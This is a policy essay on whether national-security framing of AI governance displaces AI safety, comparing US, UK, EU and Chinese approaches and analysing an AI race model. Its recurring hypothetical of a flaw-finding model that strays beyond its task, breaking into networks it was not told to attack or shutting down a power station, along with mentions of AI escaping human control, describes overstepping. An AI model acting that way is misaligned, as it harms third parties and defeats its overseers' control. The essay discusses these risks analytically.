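# Does security-driven AI governance displace AI safety?

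## Safety, security and control: what the words mean

AI safety means preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing unintended harm, while AI security means protecting against people who intend harm, such as hackers, thieves, terrorists and hostile states. In late 2023 Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute, a public body that examines frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institute's name. Governments have since increasingly treated advanced AI as a matter of national security. Some observers think this displaces safety, others think it gives safety a force it never had, and others think the answer depends on whose security is meant.

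The argument is hard to follow because the people in it use the same few words for different things. Four meanings need to be kept apart:

- Safety: preventing unintended harm from an AI system, whoever owns or operates it.
- Security: protection against a deliberate adversary.
- National advantage: a state's lead over its rivals in AI capability, markets or military use.
- State control: a government's power to decide who has an AI system, what they may use it for and who may change it.

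People in different roles will ask for different things from the same AI model. Suppose a model can find flaws in software that would let an intruder in, and can write the code to exploit them. A safety engineer wants to know whether the model, when told to test one company's network, might enter another's by mistake and do damage there, and will ask for better training and containment. A security engineer wants to know whether a criminal could use or steal the model, and will ask for stronger security. Defence ministry officials may worry mainly that a rival state will get such a model first, and will ask for a faster programme. A government lawyer wants to know who may order its use and who may switch it off, and will ask for a statute.

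### Accident and attack

There are two common ways to distinguish safety from security. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does so mainly by the direction of the harm. Safety deals with harm that a system does to the world around it, and security with harm that malicious outsiders do to the system. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by intent, and illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to see whether noise has garbled the text. But an enemy who alters the message can also compute a new checksum. The aim is still an intact message, but the sender now needs a very different tool, a code that depends on a secret key.

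The difference carries over into the mathematics. Reducing accidents is, as Qi and colleagues describe it, ordinary risk minimisation. Write $\theta$ for the settings of a system, $x$ for a situation it meets, $D$ for the spread of situations it will normally meet and $L$ for the harm done. The designer then looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)],$$

the settings with the least harm on average. An adversary doesn't draw situations at random, though. The adversary picks the worst one available, so the designer has to solve

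$$\min_\theta \; \max_x \; L(\theta, x).$$

An attacker who knows how to trigger a fault can do so every time, even if chance would trigger it only once in a million uses. A long run of ordinary jobs without an accidental intrusion is therefore decent evidence that the flaw-finding model is safe in ordinary use, but almost no evidence that it is secure, because one person with one clever prompt may be enough to cause an intrusion.

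Safety and security still depend on each other. If a thief copies a model and strips out its guardrails, the work that went into them is wasted, which is why Qi and colleagues call security a frequent precondition for safety. Lin and colleagues point out that security also depends on safety, since a model that relies on its inputs too readily (a safety flaw) gives attackers a way in. Sometimes the two aims conflict. Training a model on simulated attacks makes it more resistant to attack but can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and openness about a model's workings helps engineers debug it but may show attackers its weak points.

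The tests of direction and intent usually give the same answer, but they differ on misuse. If a criminal uses the flaw-finding model to attack a hospital, the test of direction makes this a safety matter because the harm runs outward from the system, while the test of intent makes it a security matter because the criminal means to do harm. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. The definitions listed above go by intent and put it under security. An institute that moves its staff from runaway models to bioweapons is therefore still working on safety in the report's broader usage, but has left safety for security in the narrower one. Some of the disagreement about whether security is displacing safety is probably only about which definition to use.

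Qi and colleagues argue that when people conflate safety and security, they tend to forget one of them, and that it can be either. They counted words in the technical report on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five. A word count is a crude measure, and their example of security being neglected in medicine is better. American makers of medical devices already worked under a risk-management framework meant for safety, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that they considered hackers, and Congress passed a law on the subject in 2022. Safety can be neglected too. Qi and colleagues describe an organisation so focused on strong adversaries that it passes over a cheap measure that would prevent many accidents, because a determined attacker could get round it. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming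 AI Security* (2025) compares an exclusive concern with misuse to worrying about who the pilot is and ignoring the condition of the airplane.

### Advantage and control

The same article reports that American policymakers increasingly regard technology as a form of national power, and fear that China will catch up and that it will misuse American technology. Misuse by a hostile state is a security problem under any definition, but China catching up would be a loss of American advantage, which can happen without an attack.

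The distinction matters in practice because the two concerns can lead to opposite policies. Someone worried about the security of the flaw-finding model might hold it back until defenders have repaired the flaws it has already found, while someone worried about the lead would rather finish the next version. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security turn a choice with several reasonable answers into a question of national survival, which creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". It finds the same framing in what AI companies told the US government. OpenAI urged a plan to strengthen national security, and Google wrote of a global competition in which policy would decide the outcome.

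"Control" is the most ambiguous of these words. In discussions of safety, loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it, in ways they cannot readily stop. State control concerns which people give the orders. Even if a ministry has the sole right to use the flaw-finding model and to shut it down, the model may still ignore its limits halfway through a job. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of government-linked Chinese bodies that do work similar to the British and American institutes', cites a warning from Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy. He writes that when the Chinese Communist Party has called for AI that is safe, reliable and "controllable", it has historically meant chiefly national security and sovereign control over the technology, and only secondarily the technical safety of the systems.

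### One word in Chinese

The ambiguity is greater in Chinese, where a single word, *anquan*, means both safety and security, as *bezopasnost* does in Russian. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, observe that the word does not distinguish the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests abroad from a much wider set of concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to politically sensitive content. The ambiguity persists in the English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, which a committee of China's national standards body issued in 2024 and which has "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle. FlagEval, a Chinese platform for evaluating models, has a "safety and values" category that covers whether a model helps with cyberattacks and, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP".

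Chinese officials use the word for more than politics. The second version of the framework, from September 2025, deals with loss of human control and proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) lists a third version, dated 14 September 2026. Sheehan and Singer describe a fear that AI could escape human, "and therefore the party's", control. As they phrase it, safety and state control are a single worry, and an outside reader can't easily tell how much of it concerns each.

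Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word already used for guarding people and buildings, for security. In Zhao's example, the maker of a self-driving car claims to have a countermeasure for every hazard it has identified, but an attacker gets past the signature check on a software update and changes how the car perceives the road. If the review papers call this only an *anquan* problem, the reviewer may ask for a more thorough study of hazards but not for a study of attackers. Zhao attributes the problem to forms, checklists and standards that have no place to record the difference, not to Chinese researchers failing to see it. Having one word for both also complicates negotiations. Qi and colleagues recall that Washington often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques than nuclear security techniques,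 which could reveal weaknesses in its own defences, so it had to explain which was which to countries that used the same word for both. English speakers also confuse safety and security, even though they have a word for each.

### Securitization

A government that calls something a security matter often wants to do things about it that ordinary politics would not allow. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed a theory of this in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They use "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified. Baele and Thomson set out the sequence in *Securitization Theory*. A speaker with some standing, perhaps a minister or a pressure group, declares that something is in mortal danger. It may be the state, an economy, a religion or, in some recent arguments about AI, humanity.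 An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts, the speaker can take exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers.

Suppose a minister tells parliament that a hostile state with the flaw-finding model could black out the country. If members treat this as one technological risk among many, they will hold hearings, debate the cost and amend a bill. If they accept it as a national security threat, the government may be able to requisition the model, classify the test results and forbid the company to discuss them. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call the minister's claim a securitizing move, which succeeds only if the audience accepts it. The claim may be true, but their theory concerns what such claims make possible and offers no way to tell a real threat from an invented one. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of traffic, which kills far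 more people each year than terrorism does, though governments have cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally wanted security issues moved back into normal political bargaining. Later scholars have objected that some emergencies deserve to be treated as security threats, and Rita Floyd has proposed criteria for when this is morally right. The research on HIV/AIDS that Baele and Thomson review shows why the question stays open, and it roughly parallels the dispute about AI. Stefan Elbe found that treating the epidemic as a security threat could raise awareness and bring in resources. It also favoured national responses over international cooperation, and shifted the work from civil society towards military and intelligence organisations.

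Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the United States. They coded twenty-five texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and found two ways of talking about AI as a security issue within government. Threat language names an adversary, stresses urgency and supports exceptional measures. Risk language describes conditions that might lead to harm and calls for precautions, usually through familiar regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used risk language, and its most prominent codes were "risk" and "regulation". The sample is small, the authors submitted the article in November 2024, and counting words can detect securitizing moves but can't show that anyone accepted them. The distinction is still useful because a safety institute fits easily into a policy written in the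 language of risk, but its purpose is less clear to a government that sees only adversaries.

### A test for displacement

"Security is displacing safety" ought to be a claim that evidence could refute. So let a safety function be any institute, team or rule whose job is to prevent unintended harm. Security displaces it if the function loses at least one of the following, and if security aims are the cause:

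1. Its mandate. Testers of the flaw-finding model may no longer ask whether it attacks things that nobody told it to attack.
2. Its money and staff. The question remains on the books but nobody has the time to work on it.
3. Its openness. The results go to officials with clearances, and outside researchers cannot check them.
4. Its power to delay a release. The testers find that the model strays, and it goes on sale the same week.

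An institute can lose one of these four and keep the others, or improve on one while getting worse on another. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the accountability of Britain's institute as adequate, citing its published evaluations and open-source testing software, but also holds that the change of name removed the concerns of civil society from its scope. A new name is not one of the four, though it may be a sign that one of them has gone, and somebody then has to check whether it has.

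Showing that security caused the loss is the harder half of the test. *Position* (2026) notes that the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names in the same year, and that the titles of the international AI summits went from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". But it also notes that "each shift has an independent cause", so these parallel changes are weak evidence of a common cause. Better evidence would be an official giving security as the reason for a cut, or staff moving from safety tests to security tests while the budget stays the same. One would also want some reason to think the loss would not have happened anyway.

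Narrowing, in which an institute drops some harms from its scope and keeps others, can look like displacement. When Britain's institute changed its name, it put bias and freedom of speech outside its scope. Taken alone, that is narrowing, because fewer people examine a real kind of unintended harm but testers can still check whether the flaw-finding model strays from its task. The Center for AI Policy feared a greater loss because it read the new focus as limited to harms with a clear perpetrator, which would exclude malfunction altogether. That exclusion would be displacement if security aims were behind it. Whether the Center's reading was right depends on what the institute went on to test.

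In deregulation, a government cuts safety rules because it wants fewer rules of any kind. Security rules for the same models help distinguish this from displacement. If the government cut those too, it was probably just cutting rules. If safety tests lapsed while rules against theft and foreign access grew stricter, displacement is the likelier explanation. The distinction is harder to draw when, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes, politicians defend the removal of rules in the language of security. A ministry that waives the tests on the flaw-finding model to keep a rival from getting ahead has given up some safety for national advantage. It may call this security and sincerely believe it, but the waiver does not protect the model from theft.

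## What governments now mean by AI governance

Until about 2023, "AI governance" mostly meant agreeing on principles for the people who build and use AI. In 2019 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted principles that covered fairness, transparency, robustness and accountability, and a European Commission expert group published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The typical worry was a hiring program that marked women down, or a self-driving car that failed to recognise a pedestrian. In these cases nobody intended harm, and the people who needed protection were those affected by a machine's decision.

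The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England moved attention to frontier models in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or unintentional, so the safety agenda already included security. Guo and Zhang (2026) write in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that the summit reinforced an impression that the world was converging on shared principles. That impression lasted until about February 2025.

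### The turn in Washington

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He made four points: American AI will remain the world's gold standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it takes off, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). In his best-known line, he said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025). But he also said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025).

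Most of Vance's speech is an economic argument for deregulation. He complained that restricting AI would protect established companies from newcomers, and that European rules on data and online content burdened American firms. He also discussed security. The American Bazaar quotes him as saying that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. The speech is consistent with security displacing safety, but it is only weak evidence that security was the cause, because Vance's case against safety rules was mainly about growth.

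The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) ties growth to security. It opens with President Trump calling global technological dominance "a national security imperative", and the introduction puts the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" that it must win, as it won the space race. The White House calls this security, but its argument is for national advantage. According to the plan, whichever country has the largest AI industry, from chips to applications, will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits.

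The plan drops parts of the older agenda. The White House told NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. It also asked agencies to limit AI funding for states whose AI rules might be an obstacle, and to review Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under President Biden in case they "unduly burden AI innovation". These changes are mostly deregulation, though they also somewhat narrow what NIST asks companies to consider, and none of them protects anyone from an adversary.

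Other parts survive for a new reason. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in full by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, the White House concedes that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It asks the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to run a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. Safety researchers had wanted such work for years, but the White House's stated reason is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and "other applications where lives are at stake". The plan also asks CAISI to work with developers to examine how frontier models could help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It adds that American models are ahead, so their dangers indicate what adversaries will soon have.

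That list of dangers mostly covers misuse and omits damage that a model causes with no adversary involved. However, the introduction includes a promise to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks", and a separate passage calls for agencies to prepare for AI systems that fail.

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited the plan's 103 recommendations. By 27 August 2026, the administration had completed a public output for seven and partly implemented 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the auditors could not verify the other 33 from public records. Most of the evidence they found was guidance, requests for information, task forces and calls for proposals. The count gives a hackathon the same weight as an export control, so it is a better measure of activity than of priorities.

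Officials' first statements and actions are more informative. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told Congress that the plan's priorities were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. The same month, the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The plan had also asked for enforceable screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, clearly a security measure, but the Wilson Center found no new government-wide mechanism for it. In the plan's first year, national advantage seems to have taken priority over both security and safety.

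Security became a higher priority in US AI policy in the summer of 2026. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary assessments of frontier models' cyber abilities, and three days later a presidential memorandum told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes the change in its title. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, write that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities "has veered from" the plan. "The American approach" can therefore mean quite different things even a few months apart.

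### Four governments compared

Britain, the European Union and China have also made AI a high-level policy issue, but they and the United States differ in what they want to protect and which ministries they have put in charge.

| | What it mainly protects | From whom or what | Leading bodies | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The American lead in AI; national security | Rival states, above all China; thieves and attackers | White House; Commerce Department, including CAISI; Defense Department | Export controls, model testing with developers, government purchasing, lawsuits against state AI laws |
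| Britain | National security and public safety | Criminals, hostile states, dangerous model behaviour | Science ministry, including AISI; existing regulators | Model testing by agreement, research funding, existing law |
| European Union | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Risky AI products, whatever their makers intend | European Commission's AI Office; national authorities | Bans, checks before sale, documentation, fines |
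| China | Social stability, Party leadership, national development | Hostile states, harmful content, AI beyond human control | Cyberspace Administration; Ministry of State Security | Registration, content labelling, technical standards, rules for particular services |

Britain has no general AI act. Under a 2023 white paper, existing regulators apply common principles in their own fields, so the medicines regulator oversees diagnostic AI and the financial regulator oversees lending models. Ministers placed AISI in the science ministry to study frontier models, which it can test only if companies agree. When they renamed it in February 2025, they stressed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images. These priorities resemble a security agency's, but AISI has no legal power to stop a release. It also has foreign partners, and the Wilson Center mentions a preliminary joint assessment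 by AISI and CAISI of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

The European Union has stayed closest to the 2019 agenda. Its 2024 AI Act requires companies that make "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage the risks, document the system and show that it meets the rules before they sell it. These requirements apply regardless of the company's intentions. The Act exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A 2025 code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models lists loss of control as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation, so companies that follow it must consider both accidents and attacks.

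The EU has since postponed much of this. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026), an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules for standalone high-risk systems, due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies the technical standards they need before the obligations begin. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Council statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, lists the amendment among ten packages to simplify European law, on subjects from farming to chemicals.

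The omnibus also makes some rules stricter. It bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* traces the first ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office gains a larger enforcement role. Still, the omnibus delays safety protections, and people harmed by a faulty high-risk system in 2027 will have less protection than the Act originally promised them. The stated reasons for the delay are paperwork and missing standards, so it is poor evidence that security is displacing safety and better evidence that safety rules can be delayed for other reasons.

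China's current guidance is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the standards committee TC260 drew up under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the Cyberspace Administration the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The new version has an appendix on managing the risks of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In the preface, the committee warns that AI is starting to improve itself recursively, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human foresight and control. "Preventing loss of control" is one of the framework's five principles. The committee also calls innovation the first priority.

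The framework isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed for the Chinese programme *News 1+1* (2026), describes it as a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. China makes its binding rules in smaller pieces, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) calls a "small-incision" approach. It lists rules for AI agents, companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content. A Chinese engineering centre's weekly industry digest (2026) reports that in July officials approved work on a mandatory national standard for agent safety and promised to speed up a general AI law that would balance development and security.

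The Ministry of State Security has different worries, including China's "ideological security" and the Communist Party's hold on power. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) summarises its warnings about espionage, weapons, and networks of AI accounts that could produce persuasive, human-seeming talk on an industrial scale. Days after the new framework came out, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that the minister, Chen Yixin, wanted a comprehensive AI risk control system set up quickly, as AI becomes a key area of global competition. The two bodies' concerns overlap, but the framework also contains a good deal about faulty agents that has little to do with ideology.

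### Shared words in different company

Guo and Zhang tried to measure such differences. They collected official policy texts for 2023 to 2025 from the EU, the United States and China, but not Britain. The texts included the AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They joined set phrases such as "high risk" so that a computer would treat each as one word, then recorded which terms appeared together within a fifteen-word window as it moved through the texts. For each jurisdiction, they produced a network in which points represent terms and lines connect strongly associated ones.

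To measure association they used normalised pointwise mutual information. If $p(x)$ is the share of windows that contain the word $x$, and $p(x,y)$ the share that contain both $x$ and $y$, then

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\ln p(x,y)}.$$

The score is 0 when two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they always appear together. Guo and Zhang also looked for the terms with the most links, which they read as the main object of policy, and for terms linked to other well-connected terms, which they read as the means of carrying it out.

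In the European texts, "high risk" has the most links to other terms, the governance mechanisms are procedures such as conformity assessment, and "safety" is most closely associated with "health" (a score of 0.517). In the American texts, "risk" has the most links, the mechanisms are spread across fields of use such as education, employment and finance, and "safety" is associated with "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese texts, the central term is *anquan*, which means both safety and security. It is most closely associated with "stability" (0.242), and the mechanisms deal with generated content and how to label it.

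Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things. European officials certify a product, American officials improve the reliability of a system, and Chinese officials keep an infrastructure politically stable. On this view, delegates can sign the same statement about AI safety in good faith even though their governments follow procedures that can't be compared by a common standard. Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and think it explains coordination failures that others attribute to rivalry.

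The European result looks solid, because "safety" appears in 715 of the 975 windows that contain "health". The American result is much weaker. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of them shared with "safety". If the window moves one word at a time, each word falls in 15 windows, so a single use of "robustness" in the whole set of texts would produce this result. One use is too little evidence for a theory of American governance. "Harm" shares 147 windows with "safety" but scores only 0.18, because it also appears in many windows without "safety".

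Some of the Chinese result comes from the language. English texts can have separate points for "safety" and "security", but a Chinese text that uses *anquan* for both will produce one large point, whichever meaning is intended. Guo and Zhang's American example is Biden's order, which President Trump revoked on his first day in office, so it doesn't represent the policy of the Action Plan.

As Guo and Zhang partly acknowledge, policy texts record an ideal that officials may not follow, so even a perfect map of the words would reveal little about practice. Conformity assessment is central to the European network, yet the high-risk rules that depend on it will not apply until the end of 2027. The Chinese framework has no legal force, but a company may treat it as law if inspectors use it as a checklist. Assessing practice would require knowing how many inspectors there are, what they have refused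 and which companies changed a product as a result.

Guo and Zhang also go too far in concluding that jurisdictions governing different objects cannot be competing over a single asset. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips because Chinese developers want the same chips, and American and British testers have examined a Chinese model for abilities that would matter in any country. Governments with different views of what safety is for can still agree on whether a model can break into a computer.

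### Three aims under one name

Governments now use "AI governance" for three different aims:

- Limiting harm from AI. The victims may be anyone, and the cause may be an accident, a biased system or a criminal. Europe's high-risk rules and its ban on fake intimate images belong here.
- Defending the state against AI threats. Examples are tests for help with weapons, protection of models against foreign theft, and the Chinese ministry's campaign against AI-assisted espionage.
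- Steering AI for national power. This covers subsidised exports, faster military adoption and the removal of rules that might slow domestic companies.

Some instruments serve only one of these aims. The Action Plan calls for agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to computing power in a national emergency, which adds to national power without making a model less likely to cause an accident. A European check for discrimination in recruitment software limits harm but does not address threats from hostile states.

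Pre-release testing serves all three. One set of tests on the flaw-finding model can show its maker that the model does not behave as intended, show defenders which flaws to repair, and show a defence ministry how far it is ahead of its rivals. The Action Plan explicitly combines these uses, since its evaluations of foreign AI are supposed to cover backdoors, the relative capabilities of American and adversary systems, and the state of international competition.

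Research on interpretability and control has a similar dual use, because military commanders and hospitals both need systems that follow instructions. Protecting a model from theft protects its developers' safeguards as well as their country's lead in AI. Chip export controls mainly serve defence and national power, and the White House justifies them on both grounds. Labelling AI-generated content can protect people from fraud, but it can also help a government police political speech.

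Who receives the results of such a test, and what they are allowed to do with them, is a better guide to its purpose than the name of the institution running it. If testers find that the flaw-finding model strays from its task, and can report this to someone with the power to delay its release, the test limits harm. If the report goes only to a ministry that wants to use the model, the same test may only show the ministry what it is getting. CAISI has published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but the Wilson Center found no public record of how American agencies use the findings.

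## The case that security displaces safety

Critics who think security displaces safety mostly describe the same sequence of events. National leaders come to see AI as decisive for their country's survival, so delay itself looks dangerous. Because safety rules take time, officials start to treat them as delay. They relax the rules, or keep their names and let their content change. The resulting systems are rushed and half-tested, and they make the country less secure than before.

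Suppose a ministry waives the tests on the flaw-finding model to keep up with a rival, then installs the model on its own systems. If the model acts outside its instructions and shuts down a domestic power station, the ministry will have caused the kind of damage it feared from the rival before the rival did.

### How AI becomes a matter of survival

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht focuses mainly on the first step. He was writing in 2025, days after the release of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which assumed that security services would soon play a leading part in AI. Leicht thought this was far from certain, and that people who kept predicting it were helping to bring it about. He uses "securitisation" more loosely than Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde did. For him, AI becomes more securitised whenever AI systems, or decisions about them, pass from civilian and commercial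 hands to national security officials.

In his account, heads of AI companies and well-known essayists announce that the security establishment is about to take charge of AI. Think tanks and campaigners don't want to miss the shift, so they rewrite their proposals for a security audience, and funding follows. The debate moves from whether to securitise AI to how. Eventually the prediction comes true, although hardly anyone has argued that the security establishment should take charge.

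Several groups gain from making the prediction. A developer with close government ties and high security standards is hard for a start-up to displace, and contractors that sell AI to the military benefit more directly. Safety advocates also have a motive, because Republicans who would not regulate a commercial product might agree to make a strategic one reliable. If Leicht is right, some of the pressure on civilian safety policy comes from safety advocates.

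He expects safety to suffer in several ways. Officials can dismiss outside experts for not knowing the secret facts, and can decide out of public view how much risk is acceptable. Commercial competition may become military, which encourages more corner-cutting. He also thinks the change is irreversible, since agencies and contractors will hold on to their secrets and budgets.

When Leicht wrote, he could point to a good deal of evidence against securitisation. Defence contracts for AI were small, and President Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build computing capacity for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms. That had changed by June 2026. As Senator Ted Budd (2026) described it in a letter to White House officials, the executive order of 2 June called for a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency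 decide when to share the results with researchers. Leicht had warned about this kind of secrecy, but the order doesn't show that the prophecy was self-fulfilling. Models had also become much better at breaking into computers, and Leicht accepts that at some level of capability government intervention becomes nearly unavoidable. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, before most of that progress, which fits his explanation better.

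### Why safety rules come to count as delay

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri describes a bargain he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments put off safety rules until they have a lead that nobody can challenge, and plan to deal with the risks afterwards.

His best evidence that people argue this way is the advice AI companies gave the White House in early 2025, when it asked for comments on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said that state AI laws might harm national security as well as competitiveness, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models, partly on national security grounds. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also to ensure that federal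 agencies could quickly assess any powerful AI system. So not every company that invoked rivalry asked for less scrutiny. The letters are also better evidence of which arguments companies expected to work than of what persuaded officials.

Abiri then identifies three assumptions that would have to be true for the sacrifice to make sense, and he thinks all of them fail.

The first is that a lead will last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though American firms had about ten times the computing capacity and attracted nearly twelve times the private investment. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), a later government test, found a larger gap, with the strongest Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind the American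 frontier. Eight months is still a short time in which to secure a permanent advantage.

The second assumption is that safety rules slow developers down enough to matter. Abiri answers with examples from other industries. The median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress increased the regulator's funding and set fixed deadlines. British financial firms that tested products under supervision got authorisation 40% faster. He admits that bad rules are costly, citing an American banking law that added more than $50 billion a year to banks' expenses.

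His Chinese example is awkward for his argument. To show that Chinese developers also face rules, he notes that Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, waited roughly six months for a mandatory security assessment, but a wait that long would use up most of an eight-month lead. He also reports that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. How much a safety rule delays developers therefore depends a lot on how regulators run it, and a government that fears delay has a reason to pay for fast reviewers before it abolishes the review.

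The last assumption is that being first adds more security than the missing safeguards take away. Abiri thinks the net effect is less security. Without rules on labelling and liability, AI-made propaganda and cyberattacks spread more easily. Without screening of DNA orders and testing of models, small groups come closer to making biological weapons. In the long run, states race to deploy systems they can't control.

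Most of the safeguards on this list protect against adversaries, so they count as security measures under the definitions used here. Abiri is therefore mainly describing national advantage displacing both security and safety. He finds a narrower version of this in China, where regulators dropped blanket licensing from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept the security assessments and the controls on political content.

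### A race between two teams

Standards may fall even when everyone in the race values safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's $s$ is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

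Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and the weaker one chooses a safety level of 0.6. Its score, capability minus safety, is $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$. To beat that, the stronger team needs $0.6 - s > -0.1$, so its safety must be below 0.7. If it picks 0.69, it wins, with a 31% chance of disaster. The weaker team can respond by cutting its safety below 0.59, and the stronger team then has to cut again.

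How far this goes depends on how much each team minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. In their model, a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to the loser, where $e$ is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If $e = 1$, a team considers its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If both teams know each other's capability and the stronger one is at safety $s$, the weaker must go just below $s - 0.1$ to win. That gives it an expected payoff of about $s - 0.1$. If it accepts defeat it gets $(1-e)s$. Undercutting is worthwhile as long as

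$$s - 0.1 > (1-e)\,s, \quad \text{which means} \quad s > \frac{0.1}{e}.$$

The stronger team therefore has to lower its safety level to $0.1/e$ before its rival gives up. With $e = 1$, its safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. With $e = 0.5$, the chance is 80%. With $e = 0.1$, the stronger team can take every precaution and still win. In general, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so the danger is greatest when the lead is small and the enmity is high.

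Adding teams can increase the danger, partly because the runner-up is then likely to be closer. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. They described their model as simple and said the results would need to hold up in more realistic ones.

Some of the assumptions are clearly doubtful:

- There is one finish line, and the first AI across it is transformative. If a rival has something similar eight months later, coming second is less of a catastrophe and there is less reason to gamble.
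- Safety only ever slows a team down. But an agent that ignores malicious instructions is also a better product, so some safety work helps a company compete.
- Capability is fixed. Real teams can buy chips, hire each other's staff or steal a model.
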